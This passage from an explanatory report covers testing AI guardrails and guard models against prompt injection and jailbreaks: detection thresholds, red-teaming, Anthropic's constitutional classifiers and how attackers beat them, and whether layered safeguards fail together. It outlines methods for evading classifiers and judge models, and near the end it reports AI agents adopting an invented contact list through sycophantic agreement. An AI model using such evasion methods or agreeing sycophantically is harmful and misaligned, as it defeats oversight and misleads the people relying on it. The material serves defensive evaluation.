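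The protection built into the leading models varies too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with no universal jailbreaks may still fail against individual attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. At least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 frontier models they attacked.

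### Writing the policy and setting the threshold

The insurer would do better to test its guard model on its own emails than to rely on any of these scores. It first needs a written policy on what the guard model should block, with examples of what to block and what to allow. "Please approve my claim quickly" is an ordinary customer request, but a line in an invoice that tells the software to approve the claim is an attack, however polite it is. Two staff members should independently label the same sample of emails. If they often disagree, the policy is unclear, and no guard model can follow it reliably.

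The insurer should then set the guard model's threshold on real harmless traffic, because a threshold set on other data can block far more harmless text than intended. Biswas set each detector's threshold to block 1% of the harmless texts in a public dataset. With those thresholds, Protect AI's detector blocked 40% of the harmless emails and tables, and 46% of a set of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. The larger version of PromptGuard 2 blocked 15% and 19% of the same two sets.

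The insurer could collect several weeks of emails, remove any attacks that staff find, set the threshold on half of the remaining emails and measure the false alarm rate on the other half. It should keep unusual emails, such as one in which a customer pastes a builder's instructions for drying out a wall. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which describes a guardrail in commercial use, also builds its main test sets from real traffic. Where that traffic contained too few harmless examples, the testers added a few of their own.

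The rarer attacks are, the lower the false alarm rate needs to be. In the earlier example, ten of the insurer's 10,000 daily emails were hostile, and staff found about eleven honest emails in quarantine for every hostile one. If a larger insurer received ten hostile emails among 100,000, and its guard model had the same 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, staff would find about 111 honest emails in quarantine for every hostile one.

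true alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of alerts that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Staff would find about one attack in every 112 messages they checked. At a minute per message, the checks would take almost 17 hours a day. Catching the tenth attack would add one true alert, while halving the false alarm rate would save 500 checks. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless messages.

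A threshold that strict would let more attacks through, and 90% detection is already optimistic. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the three detectors in Biswas's test missed more than half of the direct attacks in the same dataset he had used to set their thresholds. The insurer might do better to accept a guard model that misses more attacks and rely on payment limits, or to have staff check only the flagged messages that would lead to a payment.

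### Choosing the attacks

The insurer should test the guard model on attacks that neither the supplier nor its own engineers used to build or adjust it. Fomin's results suggest holding out whole sources, not just individual examples. If the engineers tuned the guard model on one public collection of injections, the final test should use another collection, along with new attacks that people wrote for the insurer. Some of these should be inside realistic invoices and photographs, since the roofer's attack would arrive that way. Once the engineers use a held-out attack to improve the guard model, that attack counts as training data, and they need a new one for the next test.

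The adaptive test follows the fixed one. The testers should know the written policy and which guard model the insurer uses, see whether each attempt succeeded, and have enough time to improve their attacks. They can save time by starting with attacks that have beaten a more resistant model. In CAISI's competition, such attacks were particularly likely to work on less resistant models, but not the other way round.

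Testing a guardrail against attackers with several levels of inside knowledge is worthwhile, because some secrets help them more than others. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports such a test of a commercial guardrail that permits only a fixed list of requests. Once attackers knew that a guardrail was there, learning exactly which model it used gave them no further advantage. The exact list of permitted requests helped them most. Even when they had the list, the guardrail stopped more than 85% of the attacks from the most capable attacking model, and it stopped at least 90% in all other conditions.

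Those attackers were language models, and they refused to write an attack in 17% to 71% of their opening attempts. Testers who count these refusals as successful defences make the guardrail look better than it is, so they should exclude refusals from the calculation and report them separately. Human expertise also makes a large difference. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, expert-guided searches found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random searches.

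### Counting repeated attempts

As with the guard model that blocked 99% of hostile emails, a low success rate per attempt adds up. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. CAISI chose five harmful tasks, such as sending a stranger the user's login code, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Evidently, some attacks worked nearly every time and others so rarely that repeating them helped little. A real attacker would change the wording between attempts, so the insurer should let its testers do the same and record the success rate after 1, 10 and 50 attempts.

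A guardrail test should also report each type of harm separately. Some of CAISI's five tasks succeeded much more often than others, and the consequences ranged from an innocuous email to ransom for stolen files. An insurer that averaged the success rates for misdirected acknowledgements and fraudulent payments would learn very little about its risk of losing money.

A test with no successful attacks leaves some risk too. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence, the insurer sets this chance to 5%:

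(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

A simple approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 trials without a success. Likewise, to show that the false alarm rate is below 0.01%, it would need to screen about 30,000 harmless messages without blocking one.

This only works if the trials differ from one another. Three hundred rewordings of the same trick are closer to one trial than to 300. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 15,000 attacks on a system that used ordinary code to check the model's answers before sending them to the user, and none extracted a secret. If the attacks had been independent, we could be 95% confident that the success rate was below 0.02%. But a single automated attacker developed them by learning from its earlier failures, so many were probably similar.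 The result is still impressive, because every defence in the same study that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. However, it applies only to that attacker and to secrets that a program can search for. The insurer has no equally simple way to recognise an inflated invoice.

### Checking the grader

The test needs a way to decide whether each attack succeeded. If an attack targets a payment, a program can compare the payment order with the correct one. For attacks meant to slant a summary, the insurer will probably use a judge model, because there are too many summaries for people to read.

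The wording of a judge model's prompt affects how well it detects attacks. Fomin tested one language model with four differently worded prompts for finding indirect injections, and it detected between 11% and 93% of the injections, depending on the prompt. With the prompt that produced the 93% rate, the model also flagged 91% of a set of harmless emails. Attackers can influence a judge as well. In Biswas's test, adding a line telling the judge model that the text was safe raised the share of attacks it missed from 71% to 81%. Nasr and colleagues checked their results by hand because they had found automatic graders unreliable.

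People should therefore grade a random sample of the results without knowing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include attacks the judge recorded as failures, which testers may be tempted to skip. Suppose the judge finds 20 successes in 1,000 attempts, and people read 100 of the 980 supposed failures and find two successes. The 980 then probably contain about 20 successes, which would make the true attack success rate about 4%, twice the judge's figure. This correction is rough because it is based on only two cases, so the insurer should have people read more of the failures before relying on it.

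### Rerunning the test

The insurer has to repeat the test whenever a supplier updates a model, because an update can make one kind of attack harder and another easier. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, testers with expert guidance found ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in xAI's Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

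Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. Young tested five guard models with seven prompt templates each. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, but Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that new documents and tools also need a retest. It recommends reporting cost, delay and loss of usefulness alongside the attack success rate, since an update may improve security by making the product slower or less helpful.

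Results can even change when the insurer has changed nothing. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes defences made of extra instructions in a model's prompt, which cut the success rate of a fixed attack on GPT-4.1-mini from 100% to 1%. An adaptive attacker then found, within 50 queries, a variant that always got past the strongest of these defences. A similar attacker, however, made no progress against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries. In later tests, the variant that had beaten the defence no longer worked on GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or their own test had differed in some way.

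So the insurer should also run the test on a schedule, perhaps monthly. Each run should include the old attacks, to catch weaknesses that have returned, and some that are new to the guard model. If the supplier allows it, the insurer can keep using a fixed version of the model and switch to a new one only after testing it.

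## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, a guardrail tested before and after release

Anthropic uses guard models called constitutional classifiers to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company has tested them with generated attacks, paid attackers and a public challenge, and has run them in its products since May 2025. Each stage exposed problems the others missed.

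*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. Anthropic began with a written policy, the "constitution", which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests then wrote questions on the policy's topics, with both harmful and harmless answers. Software translated and reworded these examples and recast some in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers added ordinary harmless conversations and trained language models to tell harmful text from harmless text. If a new danger appears, they can change the policy and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

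The first version used two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's message, and the output classifier read Claude's answer as it appeared, updating its score after every token (a word or part of a word). If the score passed a threshold, the software cut the answer off.

### The tests of the first version

Anthropic first paid outsiders to attack a prototype, a practice known as red teaming. It recruited them through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and 183 people actively took part over two months. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, though the true figure could be between about 3,200 and 7,400. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if a judge model gave it at least half the score of the answers from a model without safeguards.

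None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. Anthropic paid $95,000 in prizes. Many of the best reports exploited the judge model more than the classifiers. Some produced very long answers that scored points for their length, and others reworded the question until it was nearly harmless. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the output.

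The prototype was also unusable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. Anthropic built a version that used less compute and had a longer list of permitted content, then tested it on about 10,000 generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. This time an answer counted as a successful attack if it covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, including two harmful ones. The attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes this increase as not statistically significant. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%.

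These results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The small rise in refusals was measured on the later version.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. To succeed, they had to get detailed answers to eight questions. Nobody managed this in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. Anthropic did not report a separate refusal rate or computing overhead for this system.

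In the automated tests, no single technique had answered all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks, but the challenge soon produced one. The participants did have an advantage over real attackers, because an automatic grader showed them whether each answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated users who repeatedly set them off. The grader needed repairs because it refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question.

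Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, since a partial one would also reveal a gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because an amateur would need correct answers to many questions in a row. In a rough model, they give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a process had ten independent steps that each required a detailed answer, the attacker would complete it only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). This argument is reasonable for weapons, but it doesn't help the insurer, which loses money the first time a false claim succeeds.

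### A cheap check before a costly one

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces for Claude to reassemble, to get it past the input classifier. They could also have Claude answer in code words, which looked harmless to the output classifier because it never saw the question. Both methods made Claude less capable. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another. This difference suggests that attackers could find a version that reduces accuracy less.

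Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. This raised the cost by half, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges on without refusing them, so it can afford many false alarms. Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar arrangement for actions. The running cost is easy to estimate:

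cost = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. Together, they use about 43% of the compute needed to run the large classifier on all traffic (⅓ + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43), most of it for the first check.

The final system therefore uses an even cheaper first check, a linear probe. As Claude writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Since Claude has to compute the activations anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the cost falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure. For those exchanges, the system combines both opinions:

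final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe is harder to train than it sounds, because each training label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to give a score at every token. Two answers may begin with the same harmless sentence before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would teach the probe to rate that shared sentence as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and giving each position t in the text a weight during training:

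wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) ÷ Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

Here zₜ is the averaged score at position t, the sum covers every position s in the exchange, and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions that the probe scores low get little weight, so the shared sentence can keep its low score. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate because it would cut off a harmless answer.

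Paid red teamers attacked all four designs. A finding was "high-risk" if the attack got answers to more than five of eight questions and each of those answers was at least half as good as an unguarded model's.

| Design | High-risk findings | Attempts | Findings per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
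| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In about 1,736 hours of red teaming, testers found one attack on the final design, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. But one finding is weak evidence that the final design improved on the 2025 one. If the two were equally vulnerable, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time (e⁻³·⁷ × (1 + 3.7)). Together, the three newer designs had eight findings in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps. This comparison is also imprecise, because Anthropic changed some of the questions, the prizes and the protected model during testing.

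The bounty's participants found no universal jailbreak for the design with two external classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% with the final design. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the fall is only about a third, because the 2025 design refused 0.073%. Both intermediate designs also refused less than the final one. The cost saving is much clearer. The final design adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, while the 2025 paper reported 23.7% for an earlier model.

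### Monitoring after release

The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a new system scores live traffic without acting on it. An insurer could test a new guard model the same way, counting the legitimate emails it would have blocked before allowing it to block any.

After releasing a model, Anthropic runs a standing bug bounty besides using the classifiers, pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for new jailbreaks, and keeps several rapid responses ready. It also exempts some users from the classifiers after checking their organisations and security by hand.

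In the most serious failure that Anthropic has disclosed, the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms through which contractors give feedback on Claude. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's August 2026 Risk Report on the failure. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The cause was not a jailbreak but a setting meant for internal use, which had switched off both blocking and logging, so staff received no alert. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything these people had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming.

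Red teamers could not have found this gap by attacking the guarded product. Cunningham and colleagues had already warned that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks, and the 128-token bug in the prototype was a small example. The insurer could check for such gaps with a simple program that sends a harmless dummy attack through each route into the system every day, including routes only staff and contractors use, and alerts an engineer if the guard model fails to flag the attack.

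Anthropic has also had to decide how many harmless requests to block. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often want the same help. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and calls this a "safety margin". A blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually still gets an answer, but this lowers the quality of the answers. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers send so many of them to the older model.

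That month, researchers found that Fable 5 refused to review some flawed code for security but would fix it when asked and then write test scripts. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* reports that the US government responded with export controls and that Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Katie Moussouris, reportedly the only outside expert to read the researchers' report, argues that this was ordinary defensive work, not a jailbreak. Anthropic considered the case borderline but trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports a success rate of over 99% for the classifier, but that rate applies to one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier will block new ones.

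In August, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its biology classifier so that far fewer harmless requests trigger it. It has also drafted a scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. This answers part of Willison's complaint, because a partial jailbreak now gets a grade instead of counting as a failed attempt.

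### What outsiders have checked

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic. The red teamers were outsiders, but Anthropic chose the questions, built the graders and reported the results. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but give no separate results for those attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) records that the work also appeared at a leading machine-learning conference. However, peer reviewers do not normally repeat months of red teaming.

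When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic again assessed the evidence itself. According to Kovacs, of the news site SecurityWeek, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Those conclusions may well be right, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching them.

Independent tests of the finished product have had mixed results. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but the remaining weaknesses were larger than the averages suggested. The requests covered ten kinds of harm, many of them outside the classifiers' policy, so the result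 reflects Claude's own training more than the classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fully automated attack has since produced universal jailbreaks against the classifiers.

### What an insurer could copy

Anthropic's method of making training data should work well for the insurer, which could write a policy on hidden instructions and have a language model produce thousands of invoices with and without them. The model would not need to be unrestricted, since an instruction to pay in full is not dangerous knowledge. The insurer should still test the classifier on real emails, because a classifier trained on generated invoices may learn the generator's style, much as Fomin's classifiers learned to recognise their sources.

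The low refusal rate probably won't transfer to the insurer, where 0.05% would mean holding back only five of its 10,000 daily emails. Most people who use Claude never ask about anything close to a nerve agent, so even a strict classifier can leave them alone. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, and the cybersecurity classifiers block a large fraction of requests that Anthropic rates as low-risk. The insurer's position is closer to those cases, because nearly every email it receives asks for money and the dishonest ones are written to look like the rest.

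The insurer may not be able to use the cheapest design either. A probe needs the main model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see. The insurer could run an open model on its own servers, or use a small external classifier followed by a larger one. By Anthropic's figures, that pair costs about eight times as much to run as the version with a probe, and it is the design that the outside experts broke. For 10,000 emails a day, the extra computing cost would probably still be small compared with the wages of the staff who check the quarantine folder.

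Stopping an answer halfway makes sense for a long set of instructions, because the missing part may be the essential one. A payment can't be safely stopped halfway, so the insurer has to finish every check before it sends the order. The checks can also take longer than a chatbot's, since no customer is watching the text appear.

A small version of Anthropic's bounty would be worth running. Anthropic paid a total of $150,000 in prizes for its first bounty and its public challenge, not counting staff time. The insurer could give a dozen experienced testers a copy of its system that uses imaginary money, and pay a prize for every false claim the system approves.

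## Seven safeguards around one model, and whether they fail together

Anthropic's final design combines a probe with a classifier, and Chrome surrounds its planning model with a critic, a classifier and a list of permitted sites. Developers add layers like these because one may catch an attack that another misses, which only works if the layers miss different attacks.

Engineers who design backup systems have worried for decades that the backups might fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, report that nobody had measured this risk for any pair of the safeguards that developers put around language models, although advice to stack them is standard. They tested seven safeguards separately, in pairs and all together.

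### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose two safeguards check the same inputs. The first misses a share p₁ of the attacks and the second misses a share p₂. The share that gets past both is:

joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if knowing that one safeguard missed an attack doesn't help to predict whether the other did, and 1 if both miss exactly the same attacks. For two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks:

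independent failures (ρ = 0): 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

correlated failures (ρ = 0.6): 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%

In the correlated case, the second safeguard still cuts the share of successful attacks from 10% to 6.4%. Multiplying the two miss rates would give an estimate of 1%, which is too low because the second safeguard misses 64% of the attacks that the first one misses, compared with 10% of attacks overall.

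Correlation has the opposite effect on false alarms. In the earlier example of two approving agents, the agents would refuse nearly 10% of honest requests if their errors were independent, but only about 6.9% with a correlation of 0.6, because they would often object to the same requests. A safeguard whose errors differ from the others' therefore catches more attacks but also refuses more honest requests.

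### The experiment

Alotaibi and Ahmed mainly protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that is easily prompted into answering harmful requests. They chose a weak model because safeguards must fail often enough for researchers to study how they fail together. They used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and an automated attacker that adjusted its attacks using information about which safeguard was in place. They repeated each search three times. They later tried a second automated attacker that used a different method and had about a thirtieth of the search budget.

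| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success, first attacker | Attack success, second attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | Classifies the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Has the model answer four slightly garbled copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the protected model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
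| Middle-layer probe | Reads the model's activations halfway through | 73% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's activations near the start | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds a standing instruction that primes the model to refuse | 75% | 7% |

Against the first attacker, the guard model provided almost all the protection. Against the second, it let through 19% of attacks, barely fewer than the 22% that succeeded with no safeguard. The guard model did worse because it classified the second attacker's prompts as harmless, not because of the smaller search budget.

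The refusal prompt had the reverse pattern. It was useless against the first attacker and the best of the seven safeguards against the second, though a longer search might well have beaten it. A developer who tested with only one attacker would have kept one of these two safeguards and probably discarded the other.

### Failing on the same requests

Two safeguards could have the same weak spots even if an attacker needs a different prompt for each. To check this, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded, for each safeguard, which of the 100 requests the first attacker eventually got answered, then correlated the results between pairs of safeguards. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs that did not include the guard model.

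These figures are less alarming when compared with a control, in which the attack was run repeatedly on the unprotected model. Pairs of those runs had an average correlation of 0.62, with a range of 0.56 to 0.66. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, by at most 0.026. So no pair was distinguishable from the agreement between two attacks on a model with no safeguards.

The safeguards' failures were correlated, probably because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Accounting for this removed 71% of the average correlation. The safeguards are therefore not independent, but the experiment gives no evidence that any two of them share a flaw.

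An insurer would care more about the size of the correlation than its cause, because the formula gives the same answer whatever the cause. An expertly forged invoice is hard for any checker to recognise, so buying a checker that works differently may not help.

Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but a low correlation between a strong safeguard and a weak one is little evidence that they fail on different attacks. When one safeguard fails 3% of the time and the other about 70%, the correlation cannot go much above 0.1, even if every attack that beats the first also beats the second.

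### Failing on the same prompt

The formula applies to two safeguards that receive the same input, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave 800 finished attack prompts to every safeguard and to the unprotected model. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked a single prompt, which left the model's answers unchanged. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 of the 800, while the guard model blocked 786.

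These safeguards were working. The likelihood filter stopped every prompt from an older kind of attack that adds an unnatural string of characters. It stopped none of the first attacker's fluent prompts, because they looked normal at the thresholds the researchers had set to block 1% of ordinary instructions.

A high block rate can be equally uninformative. On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%). It prevented almost no successful attacks, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Without the results for the unprotected model, that block rate would have looked like good protection.

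### Attacking the whole stack

Neither comparison shows how often an attacker would beat all the safeguards at once. The safeguards work in sequence, and some change the prompt that later ones receive, so Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the first attacker against the full stack and several smaller combinations. They compared each result with a prediction from the separate tests, which was the share of requests on which every safeguard in the combination had failed on its own.

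| Combination | Strongest safeguard alone | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |

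None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six weaker safeguards together improved on the best of them by about seven percentage points, less than half the gain predicted from the separate tests. Multiplying the six failure rates, as if they were independent, would have given a combined failure rate of 14%, which is far too low.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to the way the safeguards interact. For the pairs, chance may explain most of it. An attack that succeeds 74% of the time doesn't succeed on the same requests in every run. With the control's correlation of 0.62, the formula gives the share of requests on which two runs against the unprotected model would both succeed:

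0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

So the same method would predict 67% for a stack of two safeguards that do nothing, when the true figure is 74%. Whatever the cause, testing safeguards separately makes a combination look safer than it is.

Interaction between the safeguards is a better explanation for the false refusals. A false refusal here is any harmless prompt that got no answer, whether a safeguard blocked it or the model refused. On 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, the unprotected model refused 8%, and adding the guard model raised the rate to 26%. When the seven safeguards ran separately, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them, but the assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused by itself. The refusal prompt and the aggregator both change how the model answers, and together they can cause refusals that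 neither causes alone. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack answered two.

Ordinary customers' messages would trigger fewer refusals than these borderline prompts, but the full set of safeguards still compares poorly with the guard model alone. Adding the other six to the guard model more than tripled false refusals and reduced attack success only from 3% to 2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

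### How far the results apply

Both protected models are small and date from 2023, and the attacks were single-message jailbreaks. The experiment did not cover prompt injection, which worries the insurer more, or the much stronger models in current products. The results also depend on the thresholds and the choice of safeguards. Five of the seven safeguards did almost nothing against the first attacker, and a stack of safeguards that each stopped half the attacks could behave quite differently.

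The method also stops working when safeguards are good, because too few attacks succeed. With no safeguards in place, the first attacker succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests to Llama-2, and correlations based on so few successes varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between repeated runs. The full stack let nothing through in 300 attempts. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 6.3%, while the best of the six let through 5.3% on its own. The prediction from separate tests was 1.3%, which was too optimistic here as well.

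### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

A guard model and a judge model may make the same mistakes even if they are bought from different companies to reduce correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. In a separate collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%.

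Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers modestly more often. In the larger collection, a shared company added about seven percentage points and a shared architecture added about eight. More accurate models also made the same mistakes more often, even when they had different makers and designs. This is a problem for an insurer that wants to combine the best models available. Different brand names don't guarantee different models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

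Shared mistakes also weaken a judge model, because it will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the judge's own company. If the insurer's triage agent and its judge misread a clause about flood damage in the same way, the judge will approve the error.

These are mistakes on exam questions that no attacker caused, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks. But they suggest that an attacker who finds a weakness in one model has a fair chance of finding it in another.

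### Committees of judges

Some developers have several judge models vote on an input instead of letting any one safeguard veto it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports that a committee of seven varied models reduced attack success from 73.8% to 19.3%. The attacks were instructions hidden in the text the judges had to grade, like the roofer's line in his invoice.

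The 73.8% starting point exaggerates the committee's advantage, because it is the rate for Gemma-3-4B, a small model that was the easiest judge to fool. The results first appeared in Maloyan and Namiot (2025), *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, where the same kind of attack fooled GPT-4 alone 45.7% of the time. An insurer could therefore get about half of the improvement by replacing the weak judge with a better one. The seven-judge committee was still fooled much less often than GPT-4, and less often than a committee of five, which was fooled 26.8% of the time. But the paper describes tests of only five judge models, so the make-up of the seven-member committee is unclear.

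The usual argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. If members err independently, a larger committee is more reliable when each member is right more than half the time, and less reliable when each is right less than half the time. Seven independent judges that an attacker could each fool 73.8% of the time would produce a wrong majority in about 92% of cases. Maloyan accepts that Gemma-3-4B does not meet the theorem's condition and credits the committee's success to the variety of its members. Committees of mixed designs outperformed committees of similar models, but their members still shared many weaknesses. Attacks developed against one model worked on another between 50.5% and 62.6% of the time.

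Voting can be less accurate than using one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the ones that were right.

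One advantage of a committee is that disagreement among its judges can flag a case for human review. In Maloyan's design, the software sends a case to a person when too few judges agree. At the insurer, a split vote on an invoice would be a good reason for a claims manager to check it. A unanimous vote is less reassuring than it seems, because every judge could have made the same mistake.

### When agents persuade one another

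Models that initially give different answers can also lose that independence by talking to each other. In the AI Village experiment, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. The other agents, which included Claude models from Anthropic, had no obvious reason to invent the same list, yet they all came to treat it as real. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, blames "sycophantic agreement" and says the episode took up more than eight hours of every agent's time. Reid and colleagues conclude that mixing models from different companies is a "real but limited barrier" to false beliefs.

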